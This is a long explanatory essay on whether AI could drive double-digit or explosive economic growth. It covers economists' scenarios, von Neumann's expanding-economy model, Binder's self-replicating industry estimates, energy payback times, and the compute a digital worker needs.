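Growth could fall far short of these curves long before land or energy ran out. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) accept most of the theory behind the curves. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving explosively, and they agree that a textbook Solow model with automation added can produce a growth explosion from ordinary-looking numbers. But they doubt that the assumptions needed for this will all hold soon. They think growth above 10% a year is extremely unlikely over the next 10 to 15 years, and they call 4–5% a more reasonable baseline. They make no claim about 2080 or 2100.

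Even growth of 4–5% a year would be a lot. At 4.7% an economy doubles in 15 years, whereas at 2% it grows by 35%. Moll and Imas advise people to decide first how much richer they expect to be in 15 years, and then work out the growth rate. Becoming ten times as rich in that time takes average growth of 16.6% a year. Since growth would start from about 2%, it would have to end well above that average. If it climbed steadily, it would pass 30% before the fifteenth year.

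Moll and Imas point to a bet that real US output per person will grow by less than 15% in every year through 2033. According to EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook*, the bet measures growth from the previous peak, so a rebound from a recession would not count, and the economist Arnold Kling reads the odds as four to one against a year of 15% growth. At those odds, betting on 15% growth makes sense only for someone who thinks its probability is at least one in five. The bet is a loose test of the baseline, because the sceptics would win even if growth reached 12%.

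### Five assumptions

Moll and Imas argue that double-digit growth requires all of the following:

1. Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on the things that machines make.
3. Someone buys the output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyber incidents do not destroy economic value.
5. AI automates research, and technology improves explosively.

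The assumption about spending is the least obvious. Suppose machines take over the industries that receive half of all spending, and productivity rises by 30% a year there and by 2% a year in the other half. If the elasticity of substitution between the two halves' products is 0.5, people spend a shrinking share of their income on the products that become cheap.

| Year | Share of spending on the automated half | Growth of output over the next year |
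|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 15% |
| 10 | 23% | 8% |
| 20 | 8% | 4% |
| 30 | 3% | 3% |

Growth slows in this example because an industry's progress counts toward growth in proportion to what people spend on its products, not because anything goes wrong with the machines. With an elasticity of one, the spending shares would stay at one half and growth would stay at 15%. Moll and Imas list messy jobs, services that people value for the human relationship, and scarce physical inputs as things that could absorb the spending.

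Cyber incidents seem to be a weaker constraint on growth. A single attack lowers the level of output, but if attacks destroy the same share of output every year, the growth rate doesn't change. To cut growth from 15% to 5%, that share would have to rise by about nine percentage points in the first year and keep rising after that. Fear of attacks could slow growth more than the attacks themselves if it made firms slow to hand their systems over to AI.

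Double-digit growth does not require explosive research, though such research would make it easier to reach and sustain. An economy could grow that fast for a while by adding AI workers alone. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, growth can exceed 30% with fixed technology if digital workers are cheap enough.

Moll and Imas also reject the idea that AI is like a million new workers joining the economy. The comparison is weak, at least while automation is incomplete. A million people could spread across every kind of job, including those that limit output in the rest, and would spend most of their wages. Digital workers can do only the jobs that AI can do, and their income goes to their owners.

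### Three scenarios to 2030

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), from a research institute at Anthropic, is the most detailed attempt to put numbers on these conditions. It divides production into single pieces of work, such as the review of one contract, each done by either a person or capital. When AI automates a piece of work, capital takes it over, and when AI augments it, a person still does it but in less time. The model therefore has no separate stock of digital workers, and compute is part of the capital stock. People and capital are perfect substitutes within any one piece of work, while the elasticity of substitution between pieces is 0.5, as in the spending example.

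In all the scenarios, AI affects only cognitive occupations, which employ 62% of US workers. When the rental price of capital rises by 1%, its quantity rises by 3%. The scenarios differ mainly in how much work AI can do, how widely firms use it and how much it saves.

| At the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work within AI's reach | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Part of that work actually done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
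| AI's share of all work | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Fall in the cost of that work | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| Part of AI's work that needs no person | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| Output compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Growth of output over the past year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour share | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios. They surveyed about 11,000 US adults about AI's future abilities and use, and the answers imply a median growth rate of 5.3% for 2030. Moll and Imas's baseline is close to that rate and to the substantial scenario.

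The 15.4% in the extreme scenario comes from very fast automation. AI's share of all work rises from 1.4% in mid-2026 to 30% three and a half years later, while the saving on each piece of work also grows. Higher measured productivity accounts for 7.3 of the 15.4 points, and most of the rest comes from additional capital. Research contributes almost nothing. AI makes the economy richer, which increases spending on research, but the resulting ideas take decades to accumulate. By 2030 the stock of ideas is only 0.6% larger than it would have been without AI. Korinek and colleagues think this is probably a lower bound, since better ideas do not lead to more automation in the model.

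The scenario's weak point is the capital it needs. By 2030 its capital stock is 56% larger than it would be without AI. By the paper's own figures, that extra capital is worth more than twice the output of the United States in 2024. Building it between mid-2026 and 2030 would take roughly half of output every year, on top of ordinary investment. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) projects $10.3 trillion of investment in US data centres over 2025–2032, or 3.6% of output a year, and finds that even this would exceed the canal, railroad, electrification, highway and telecommunications booms relative to the economy. The actual cost could be smaller than the model implies, because the model treats chips like any other capital, which loses 5% of its value a year. Chips wear out or become obsolete faster, so each dollar invested in them has to earn more each year, and a smaller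 stock can do the same work. The gap between the investment required and the investment projected is still large enough to make 15% growth by 2030 very hard to believe.

In the central setting of Korinek and colleagues, output ends up 32% above its path without AI. The gain is 21% if capital is less responsive and 43% if capital is unlimited at an unchanged return. They admit that the central setting assumes more capital than five years of saving at historical rates would supply, but argue that much of this capital is compute, which a world market finances and firms can build in a year or two.

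Growth at that rate could not continue forever in this model, because people still do the physical work. Suppose that AI eventually did all cognitive work for free, displaced workers all found other jobs, and capital was available at an unchanged return. Under the model's equations, output would then reach about seven times its level without AI, and that ratio would rise no further. But a sevenfold gain is enough for more than a decade of growth at 15%, so the need for human workers limits the total gain without necessarily making growth slow.

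### Nordhaus's tests

If growth were about to take off, some early signs might already appear in economic data. Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, built a model to identify them. He defines a singularity as a boundary beyond which growth rises sharply. Whether the economy crosses it depends mainly on how easily information can replace other inputs. Hanson describes a typical simulation in the blog post *Failed Singularity Model*. The number of workers is constant, technical progress makes capital 10% more effective each year, and the elasticity of substitution between labour and information capital is 1.25. Growth accelerates under these assumptions, even though the rate of technical progress stays constant.

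It does so because more effective capital adds to output in proportion to capital's share of income, and with an elasticity above one that share keeps rising. As long as the quantity of capital grows in step with output,

growth of output = 10% × (capital share / labour share)

Growth is then 5% when capital earns a third of all income, 10% when it earns half and 30% when it earns three quarters. Wages in such an economy grow 80% as fast as output, so wage growth should speed up too.

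Nordhaus derived six predictions about which way measurable quantities should move, including that productivity growth should accelerate and that capital's share of income should approach 100%. The capital share was rising, but productivity growth was slowing, and Hanson reports that four of the six quantities were moving the wrong way. According to *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, Nordhaus concluded that there would be no singularity before 2100.

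Later data have widened the gap between the two signs. If the simulation described the US economy, growth should have risen from 5.6% to 8.9% as the labour share fell after 2000, but output per hour is growing no faster than its long-run average. Labour productivity grew somewhat faster in the year to early 2026, at roughly 2.5%. But CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* cites a Federal Reserve measure of total factor productivity that rose by only 0.07%. This measure excludes the effects of adding capital and of working existing staff and equipment harder. Most firms use AI lightly or not at all, and Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that AI's effect on productivity has been small so far and that the recent pickup probably has causes older than generative AI.

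These results show that a takeoff has not started, but they are much weaker evidence about when one might. Nordhaus's tests suit a model in which growth speeds up gradually, with decades of warning. In Hanson's model, machine workers have no effect on growth until they become cheaper than people, so an economy could fail every test a few years before a takeoff. The tests therefore provide little support for the date of 2100.

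### What AI investment has added so far

US spending on data centres and their equipment has already reached about 2.5% of output, or $840 billion a year. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's main model of the US economy to estimate how much the AI boom has raised output. By the third quarter of 2026, data-centre spending above its earlier trend came to 1.3% of output but had raised output by only about 0.3%. Furman assumes that three quarters of the spending goes on imports, which add nothing to domestic output. Including the effect of the rise in share prices that came with the boom, the estimated increase in output is about 0.6%.

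The newer estimate is a better measure of what AI investment has added than one Furman made a year earlier, which seemed to show the opposite. *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reported Furman's calculation that US growth in early 2025 would have been close to zero without investment in data centres and information technology. Furman subtracted this spending from the total and left everything else unchanged. The newer estimate also allows for imports and for higher interest rates, which hold back other investment.

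Furman's estimate counts only demand, meaning the spending on construction, equipment and whatever shareholders buy with their gains. It leaves out any increase in productivity, so it does not measure what AI workers produce. It also covers only the United States. The imported chips are part of other countries' output, so the effect on the world economy must be larger than the US effect alone would suggest.

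The boom does bear on Moll and Imas's assumption that firms will invest. Firms are investing on a historic scale, but Van Nieuwerburgh expects the capital spending of five large technology companies to exceed their combined operating cash flow for the first time in 2026. Further growth in compute therefore depends increasingly on lenders and outside investors. Some of the money may also be diverted from other projects. Private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centres fell from 16.8% of US output in 2023–24 to 16.1%.

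Even a very large investment boom adds little to growth if the capital earns an ordinary return. At the 11.5% gross return that Korinek and colleagues use, investing 3.6% of output a year raises growth by about 0.4 percentage points. If a data centre earned back half its cost each year, like the machines in the first example of saving-driven growth, the same spending would add 1.8 points. To reach double-digit growth, society would have to invest much more of its output in AI capital, or that capital would have to be far more productive than in either example.

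### Coordination among agents

Capable AI may have changed the economy so little partly because companies are more than collections of skilled individuals. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *The Economics of Intelligence*, argue that economic transformation depends on two thresholds, one for competence (an agent's skill at things like coding or mathematics) and one for coordination (the ability of many agents to work together). In Imas's summary, a single agent is the wrong thing to study, because the economy changes only when whole organisations compete with one another using AI. Most benchmarks measure competence, so they could miss the improvement that matters most, which is in coordination.

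The argument builds on Ronald Coase's explanation that firms stop growing when organising one more activity inside the firm costs more than buying it from outside. Suppose each pair of workers in a firm spends 1% of one worker's time keeping each other informed. Ten workers form 45 pairs and lose less than half a worker's time. A hundred workers form 4,950 pairs and lose half of all their time, and beyond that size an extra worker lowers the firm's output. Making each worker twice as skilled doubles output but leaves the best size at about a hundred. Halving the time each pair needs also doubles output, but by doubling the best size. If AI agents could coordinate well enough, firms might grow far beyond today's limits. Imas and colleagues expect AI's effects to appear in wages before they appear in employment or market structure.

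A company gains little from being able to add a million AI agents if it cannot coordinate them. But this limits the size of a firm, not the number of firms. By the doubled-earth argument, an economy with twice as many workers and machines could have twice as many companies of the present size. Poor coordination can therefore delay the point at which agents replace whole teams, but it stops holding back growth once a group of agents can do what an ordinary company does.

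### How much full automation would change

Economists who expect much faster growth reply that most of these obstacles concern either how soon machines take over or the work that people still do in the meantime, and that both problems disappear once machines can do everything. Trammell and Korinek find that automating all production would raise growth dramatically, even without automated research. In Restrepo's model, the economy eventually automates every bottleneck.

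Growth may also speed up well before that point. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports that in the GATE model, growth can exceed 20% a year when AI does only 30% of tasks, though exceeding 30% requires automating 50–70% of them. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, growth is 15.4% when AI does 30% of work. In both models, partial automation can produce double-digit growth, but only with a great deal of new capital in a short time.

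Much faster growth has some historical precedent. Growth accelerated with farming and industry, and Tamay Besiroglu points out in Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?* that poorer countries catching up with richer ones have often grown by more than 10% a year. Those countries could copy technologies and buy machines that already existed elsewhere, so the precedent is imperfect. Still, it shows that firms, workers and governments can adjust to double-digit growth for years at a time.

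The reply refutes the claim that growth must always stay slow, but Moll and Imas do not make that claim. It mostly concedes their point about the next 10 to 15 years, since it describes an economy that does not yet exist and leaves open how long the transition will take. Both sides could be right if growth is 4–5% into the late 2030s and much faster afterwards.

Full automation also removes fewer of the obstacles than the reply suggests. It deals with slow adoption, poor coordination and messy jobs, but it does not create scarce physical inputs or replace people in services that buyers specifically want from a person. Those services would slow growth only if people spent an ever larger share of their income on them, which Restrepo thinks unlikely. Cyberattacks could become more damaging as machines run more of the economy. Finding buyers could also become harder, because wages would no longer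 pay for most consumption. Owners would have to spend the income themselves, reinvest it or pass it on, and a model that sets a high saving rate by assumption also assumes that they do.

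## How fast machines could reproduce themselves

Once machines can do every job, an economy can grow only as fast as its machines can make more machines. The formula sA − d represents that speed with A, the yearly output of one machine. But building a robot takes motors and chips, making chips takes a factory, and the factory needs steel, glass and electricity, so A has to stand for hundreds of industries that supply one another. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to calculate the growth rate of such a system.

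### Von Neumann's expanding economy

Von Neumann presented the model at a Princeton seminar in the winter of 1932 and published it in German later that decade. The English translation, *A Model of General Economic Equilibrium* (von Neumann 1945), describes an economy as a list of processes. Each process takes in fixed quantities of some goods and, one period later, yields fixed quantities of others. Doubling the inputs doubles the outputs. A lathe that survives the period counts as an output, but as a different good from a new lathe. A process that takes three periods is treated as three one-period processes, with half-finished goods passing between them.

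Von Neumann's growth model has no separate workforce. It assumes that labour can expand without limit and counts only the "necessities of life" that workers consume. A process that needs a welder takes in the welder's food and housing just as it takes in steel. Society reinvests everything beyond those necessities. This treatment of labour is far-fetched for people, since nobody can raise and train a welder in a year. It suits robots much better, because their necessities are electricity and spare parts, and a factory can make more of them.

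Growth is balanced when the quantity of every good rises by the same factor each period, here written G. Let R be the interest factor, meaning one plus the interest rate. Two conditions must hold:

for every good: G × quantity used ≤ quantity produced

for every process: R × cost of inputs ≥ value of outputs

The first condition means that the economy cannot use goods it has not made. The second means that no process earns more than the interest on its inputs, since investors would otherwise rush into it and bid up the prices of those inputs. The model's other two rules are that a good in surplus has a price of zero and that nobody runs a process that loses money.

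These rules make G and R equal. Goods with a positive price leave no surplus, so the economy's total output is worth G times its total input. The processes in use earn just enough to cover interest, so total output is also worth R times total input. Von Neumann proved that a solution always exists, that every solution has the same G, and that no other mix of processes could grow faster. If G is less than one, the economy shrinks even with the best mix of processes.

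Growth equals the interest rate only if nobody consumes any profit. If owners save part of their profits, growth equals the interest rate times the share they save, according to the History of Economic Thought website's *Von Neumann System*. For example, if the interest rate is 60% and owners save half their profits, growth is 30%. Morishima (1960), in *Economic Expansion and the Interest Rate in Generalized von Neumann Models*, let consumption respond to prices, wages and interest, and found that balanced growth was still possible.

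### Robots, chips and a missing part

An example economy has two goods, robots and chips, and starts with three robots and two chips. Making a robot uses up 0.2 robots and 0.2 chips, and making a chip uses up 0.45 robots and 0.2 chips.

| | Robots used up | Chips used up |
|---|---|---|
| Making 6 robots | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Making 4 chips | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| Total | 3 | 2 |

Three robots and two chips become six and four, then twelve and eight. The growth factor is 2, so the interest rate must be 100% per period. Prices have to fit that rate, and they do if a chip costs 1.5 times as much as a robot, because the inputs for each product are then worth half as much as the product itself.

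The economy can double immediately only because it starts with the right mix of robots and chips. If it started with five robots and one chip, it would have more machines but could make only five new ones, because each takes a fifth of a chip. If it made three robots and two chips, 3.5 of the original robots would stand idle and doubling would start one period late.

This economy is a closed loop, meaning it makes all its own inputs, including its workers. Now suppose every chip also needs a lens, and a fixed group of craftsmen can grind only 64 lenses per period.

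| Period | Robots | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 24 | 16 |
| 5 | 96 | 64 |
| 6 | 256 | 64 |
| 7 and after | 256 | 64 |

The lens shortage has no effect for five periods. The number of robots then jumps once more, because chips that would have been used to make more chips go into robots instead. After that, growth stops. Halving the number of lenses needed per chip would let the number of chips double one more time. If the supply of lenses grew by 3% per period, the economy would eventually grow at the same rate.

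### A factory for the Moon

In the summer of 1980, a study group convened by NASA and the American Society for Engineering Education at the University of Santa Clara examined closure in detail. Its proceedings, *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath 1982), proposed landing a 100-ton "seed" factory on the Moon, including 12 tons of paving robots and 4.4 tons of mining robots. The factory would build a copy of itself from lunar material within a year. If every factory built one copy a year, there would be 1,024 factories after ten years.

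The group recognised that proving closure would require listing every screw, spring and rod in the factory, then showing that the factory could make each of them in the right numbers within the year. It did not compile the whole list, but argued that closure was plausible. The official summary of the chapter, *Replicating systems concepts* (1982), describes the factory as remotely controlled, so people on Earth would still have done some of the work.

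Small gaps in what the factories can make for themselves matter a great deal in such a plan. If a tenth of each copy's mass had to come from Earth, the first copy would need 10 tons of imports. In the tenth year, when 512 factories each built a copy, the imports would total 5,120 tons.

### What American industry could do

A national economy already makes nearly everything its industries use, and governments record who buys what from whom. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, has used those records to calculate how fast American industry could reproduce itself if machines did all the work. Binder (2026), in the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, took the US input-output tables for 2017, which give the purchases of 398 sectors, and added data on each industry's buildings and equipment and how fast they wear out. For every product, output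 has to cover three uses:

output = materials used up + replacement of worn-out capital + g × capital in use

Here g is the growth rate, and the answer is the highest g that some mix of the 398 sectors can sustain. A single made-up industry shows the arithmetic. Suppose a dollar of yearly output takes 55 cents of materials, 60 cents' worth of buildings and machines, and 5 cents a year to replace what wears out. That leaves 40 cents for expansion, so the industry can grow at 40/60, or 67% a year, and double in just over a year. (In the AK formula, this is an A of 0.75 and a d of 0.083, with everything saved.)

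The result depends heavily on how many hours a week factories run, so Binder calculated it for four levels of use.

| Use of equipment | Growth rate, free labour | Growth rate, with robots and compute | Doubling time, with robots and compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in current operations | 61% | 56% | 1.2 years |
| Full capacity on existing shifts | 77% | 72% | 1 year |
| Round-the-clock staffing, as in wartime | 85% | 79% | 11 months |
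| Every hour of the week, no stoppages | 138% | 126% | 7 months |

These rates compound continuously, so growth at 56% adds 75% over a year. Binder expects an automated economy's growth rate to fall between those in the last two rows, since robots could work all night but machines would still need to cool and tools would still wear out. The calculation assumes that machines wear out with age. If they wore out in proportion to use, the rate in the last row would be about 9 percentage points lower.

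The second and third columns differ little because robots and computers make up a small part of the economy's capital. Binder assumes that a $30,000 robot body, working round the clock, replaces about four full-time workers. If robots cost ten times as much and replacing people took ten times as much compute, the wartime rate would fall from 79% to 46%. In the fastest-growing mix, robots are 1.4% of output and data centres 0.5%, while construction and machinery make up 37%, compared with 6% today. Such an economy mostly has to reproduce ordinary capital like buildings, machine tools, metalworks and power plants.

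The same equipment now supports growth of only about 2% because, with a fixed workforce, very little output goes into expansion. Binder notes in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that Americans consume about four fifths of what they produce, and that most of their investment replaces worn-out capital.

Binder repeated the calculation for 18 rich countries, using coarser data on 45 sectors. Excluding Ireland and the United Kingdom, whose figures have known faults, growth rates with free labour range from 39% in Germany to 68% in France and average 54%. The United States also comes out at 54%, below its 61% in the detailed tables, because grouping industries together hides the faster ones. The agreement makes it unlikely that the result is a quirk of American statistics. The comparison cannot reveal an error in the method, however, and it does not include China, the world's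 largest manufacturer.

The capital data are also less detailed than the 398 sectors suggest. The government publishes capital stocks for only about 70 broader industries, so each sector uses the figure for its parent group. Binder also measures physical output, not GDP. Moll and Imas's argument about spending implies that doubling steel, machines and electricity would less than double GDP if people spent most of their income on other things.

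### Counting robots instead of factories

Davidson and Hadshar, writing for Forethought in 2025, had already reached a similar figure with much simpler arithmetic. Their preferred method compares what factories produce with what the factories are worth. US manufacturing added about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022, using $5.4 trillion of physical capital. At that rate, the sector would need about two years to produce as much capital as it has, or about 17 months if new capital were used immediately and nothing wore out. Davidson and Hadshar then allow for factories that run day and night under better management, which lowers their estimate to about a year or less.

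Davidson and Hadshar's other method estimates how soon a robot could pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times as many hours, at twice the average pace, would do $240,000 worth of work a year. If it costs $100,000, it earns that back in five months. But this price includes only a small yearly charge for the factory that made the robot. If that charge spreads the factory's cost over ten years, an economy that has to build a new factory for each year's doubling would pay ten times as much for the factory each year. Davidson and Hadshar therefore raise the estimate to one or two years, then lower it to about a year because cheap AI would do the design and office work.

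At the prices in Binder's tables, a robot pays for itself in about six weeks, but the economy around it takes about a year to double because its steelworks and power stations have to double too. The payback time of a single robot is therefore a poor guide to how fast the economy can grow. Davidson and Hadshar also give the payback method less weight. Their main text suggests a result of a year, while their appendix concludes with "a few years".

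The number of robots in the world has grown much more slowly than any of these estimates, most recently doubling in six years, or about 12% a year. This doesn't refute the estimates, because today's robots do not build themselves, and buyers want only as many as they can use alongside people. Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have all doubled in about two years at times, but this only weakly supports the estimates. A new product can double quickly while it is small because a large economy supplies its materials and factories, and it is harder to double those suppliers as well.

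### Waiting for factories

So far new capital has started work as soon as someone paid for it. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder uses a simple equation to show what happens otherwise. If capital takes τ years to start working and nothing wears out,

g = A × e^(−gτ)

where e^(−gτ) is how small the economy was, relative to now, when builders began the capital that is starting work today.

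| Delay | Growth rate if A is 0.8 | Growth rate if A is 1.6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 160% |
| 1 year | 49% | 75% |
| 2 years | 38% | 54% |
| 5 years | 24% | 32% |

A long delay slows growth and also reduces the gain from better machines. With no delay, doubling the productivity of machines doubles the growth rate, but with a five-year delay it raises the growth rate by only a third.

In the full model, the wartime rate of 79% falls to 60% if buildings take an extra year to become useful, and to 49% if they take two. Binder considers a delay of half a year realistic for buildings and a month for equipment. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, and because builders use materials gradually, the average beam or pipe sits idle for only about half the construction period. But most factories take one to two years to build.

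Chips and large data centres take longer still. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a major upgrade of a chip factory takes about two years and that Meta's largest planned data centre will take four or five. According to *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, AI could plan a chip factory ten times as fast and do its engineers' work at least a hundred times as fast, but production probably still wouldn't speed up much.

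An economy growing at 60% a year becomes six times as large in three years. If a chip plant takes three years to build, builders must start six plants for every one they finish. That is affordable while chips are a small part of the economy, as they are in Binder's model. Starting so many plants would slow growth considerably if digital workers needed far more computing than Binder assumes.

### Gaps in the loop

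The lens in the two-good economy had no substitute and no second supplier. Input-output tables are bad at identifying such items because they record dollars and treat everything in a sector as one product. A single Dutch company makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, but the tables show only how much chipmakers spend on machinery. Binder's model also has no growth in trade, so it effectively assumes that American industry could make more of whatever it now imports, at the same cost. This is the weakest part of the calculation, and dividing the economy into more sectors would help only if it separated the scarce items from other products.

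Missing human skills may be less of a problem at first. Binder points out that if one task in twenty still needs people, workers freed from the other nineteen can move to it, so production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of labour. That is a little over four doublings, or about five years at 14 months each. But this assumes the freed workers can do the remaining task. If that task is servicing chip-printing machines, a former accountant would need years of training, and the shortage would begin well before output had grown 20-fold.

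Even so, a gap of this kind puts a ceiling on the economy rather than slowing its start, and the ceiling rises as the loop gets closer to closing.

### Energy payback

A power system has to generate the energy that goes into building the next one. If a solar plant takes T years to return the energy used to make it, an economy that runs on such plants cannot grow faster than 1/T a year, even if it needs no other inputs. In the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder estimates that T is 1.6 years for an economy that has replaced its fossil fuels with today's solar technology. This caps growth at 64% a year. Including other inputs lowers the cap to 48%, a doubling time of 17 months. This version of the model leaves out delays and everything that exists only for human workers. With current fuels, it would allow growth of 115%.

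In that solar economy, electricity takes by far the longest of any sector to return its own inputs, while machine tools take about a month. Cheaper solar power would therefore raise the maximum growth rate more than better robots would.

Binder also designed a power system for an economy that doubles very quickly. Its solar panels last one year instead of 25, because making them last through several doublings of the economy would waste material. The system, including storage and transmission over 1,000 kilometres, would take about ten days to generate as much energy as was used to build it. Once the factories that make it and the delays in building them are included, the system could double in about 16 days.

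This is a theoretical limit for one sector. The design relies on a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes on a large scale, and Binder thinks that vehicles, robots and chips, with their long supply chains, might hold growth back more. The calculation shows that energy payback need not keep doubling times above a year forever, but not that a whole economy could double in weeks.

### If people consume some of the output

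Von Neumann's growth rate is a maximum because it assumes that society reinvests everything beyond necessities. Binder adds the other costs one at a time, then relaxes this assumption.

| Costs included, each added to those above | Current use | Wartime use | Every hour of the week |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (free labour) | 61% | 85% | 138% |
| Robots and compute | 56% | 79% | 126% |
| Costlier mining and energy | 51% | 70% | 120% |
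| Construction and delivery delays | 45% | 59% | 95% |
| Household consumption | 23% | 32% | 57% |

Apart from how many hours factories run, consumption makes the largest difference in the table. The bottom row, which corresponds to doubling times of 1.2 to 3 years, assumes a household that plans ahead, as in the Euler equation, and saves a little over half of what is left after replacing worn-out capital.

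In the made-up industry with 67% growth, saving half of the output left after replacing worn-out machines gives 33% growth. Saving half of total output gives 29%, because the replacements have to come out of that half. The United States puts about 13% of its output into buildings, equipment and housing. If the industry reinvested only that much, it would grow by 1.4% a year, no faster than the economy grows today, even though its machines could double every year.

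Binder replies that competition would raise saving. If two equal countries can each grow at 80% and one reinvests everything while the other consumes half, the first is more than twice as large after two years. Governments worried about a rival's army, or firms worried about its factories, would have a strong reason to keep up. The production data cannot test this argument, because it is about motives. A reader who shared Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), on the Effective Altruism Forum thought the analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little evidence about how likely it is. That is fair, because the calculation begins after full automation and assumes the decision to reinvest.

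### Starting from the wrong mix

Today's economy is unbalanced, like the one with five robots and one chip. It has plenty of shops, offices and houses but few machine-tool makers, and it has to correct that imbalance before it can double every year. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculates the fastest way to do this, assuming that machines can already do every job and that nobody's consumption falls below its present level.

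Machinery and metals double within months because their output starts so small. Electricity and other utilities are the slowest of the sectors that matter. If society saves half its output and new capital takes half a year to start working, utilities need 4.3 years for their first doubling but only 2.3 more years for their second. Stripping existing buildings and equipment for parts would save a few months at most, since most are houses or in use.

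The economy's first doubling can happen without a national effort. In a simpler version of the model, investors put a fixed share of output into a self-reproducing sector, which then reinvests everything it makes. The economy doubles in about five years if that share is 13%, and in only about twelve if it is 0.1%, because compounding makes up for most of the difference.

### Methods that suit cheap labour

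All these rates assume that robots work exactly as people do now, in the same buildings and with the same tools, but an automated economy would have reasons to change that. In the third part of the series, Binder removes offices, payroll departments and driver's cabs. Assuming wartime use of equipment and short delays, this raises growth from 68% to 88% a year. Cheaper machines that wear out sooner would raise it further, because a machine's output in its later years matters little when the economy will soon be many times larger.

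Older production methods would also allow faster growth. The growth rate that Binder calculates for the American economy with free labour has more than halved since 1947, because industry replaced workers with expensive equipment. A 1947 steel mill employed more people per ton but needed less machinery, so it is the better one to copy if robots make labour cheap. With all such changes included, Binder's central estimate is growth of 100–200% a year, or a doubling every four to eight months.

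Removing offices is the most convincing of these gains. The figures for flimsier machines come from engineering guesses that Binder got from the AI model Claude, and no measurements support them. It is also hard to say how a 1947 plant would perform with 2026 robots.

Davidson and Hadshar also expect robots to multiply faster as experience accumulates. From the cost records of other industries, they infer that the number of robots would double between one and five times before the growth rate doubled. If the growth rate doubled after every three doublings and the first doubling took a year, the first three would take three years, the next three 18 months and the three after that nine months. As evidence that very short doubling times are physically possible, they mention that rats can double their numbers in about six weeks. But rats don't have to produce the food they need to multiply, whereas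 robots would have to produce their own inputs, such as steel.

### What to measure

The estimates range from a few months to about three years, and better data on a few quantities would narrow that range. One is the number of hours a week that highly automated plants actually run. With delays included, running equipment non-stop instead of at current levels raises Binder's growth rate from 45% to 95%, a bigger change than making robots ten times as expensive. Another is the time from the start of construction to full production, which companies know but the national accounts do not record for each industry.

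Statisticians could track the hours of human work that go into a finished robot, including work by its suppliers and their suppliers, to see whether robots are getting closer to reproducing themselves without people. Neither figure above would show this, but input-output tables already allow a rough estimate. If the hours fell steadily towards zero, robots would be getting closer, even if their number was still growing slowly. If the hours levelled off, those remaining would show which jobs still needed people.

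The most direct test would be a modern version of the 1980 inventory, in which an industrial site tries to copy itself and its operators publish how long this took and what they had to buy. A site that copied itself in three years without buying anything would be better evidence of self-sustaining growth than one that took one year but bought a tenth of its parts, because the second could keep doubling only as long as its suppliers also kept doubling.

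## How much compute a digital worker needs and what it costs

Binder's growth rates depend on robots and computing being cheap. In office work, which needs no robot bodies, compute is most of what a digital worker costs. The number of digital workers that an economy can run is

digital workers = Q × E / c

Q is the compute available to run digital workers, in operations per second. c is the compute one worker would need if AI software were as efficient as the human brain, and E is the software's efficiency relative to the brain. If a program needs ten times as much computation as a brain to do the same work, E is 0.1. Doubling software efficiency has the same effect as doubling the number of chips, and the gains multiply. If the stock of chips grows 2.6-fold in a year and software efficiency doubles, the economy can run 5.2 times as many digital workers.

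### An estimate from the brain

The brain is the only known machine that can do all human work, so it offers a starting point for estimating c. Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). The most direct method counts signals. A brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections between neurons, and each carries 0.1 to 1 signals per second on average. If a computer needs 1 to 100 operations to reproduce each signal's effect, the total is 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 is enough.

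An H100 chip performs about 10^15 operations per second, so on the central estimate one chip has the capacity of one brain. Across the full range, one chip could have the capacity of anywhere from 0.01 to 100 brains. Restrepo's figure of 10^16 to 10^18 lies mostly above this range. All these numbers describe hardware and assume that the right software exists, so they provide no information about E.

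### What AI agents use

Companies already run AI agents, programs that work through a task in many steps, so researchers can measure how much compute these agents use. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes a test that replays recordings of agents fixing problems in public software in up to 200 steps. The tester keeps adding agents until the system can no longer serve them all at a set speed.

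NVIDIA reports that, by this test, one of its GB300 chips can run 57.5 coding agents at once, while one of its older H200 chips can run 1.4. An H200 performs as many operations per second as an H100, and a GB300 performs roughly two and a half times as many. An agent therefore takes up about 10^15 operations per second of capacity on an H200 and less than 10^14 on a GB300, both within Carlsmith's range.

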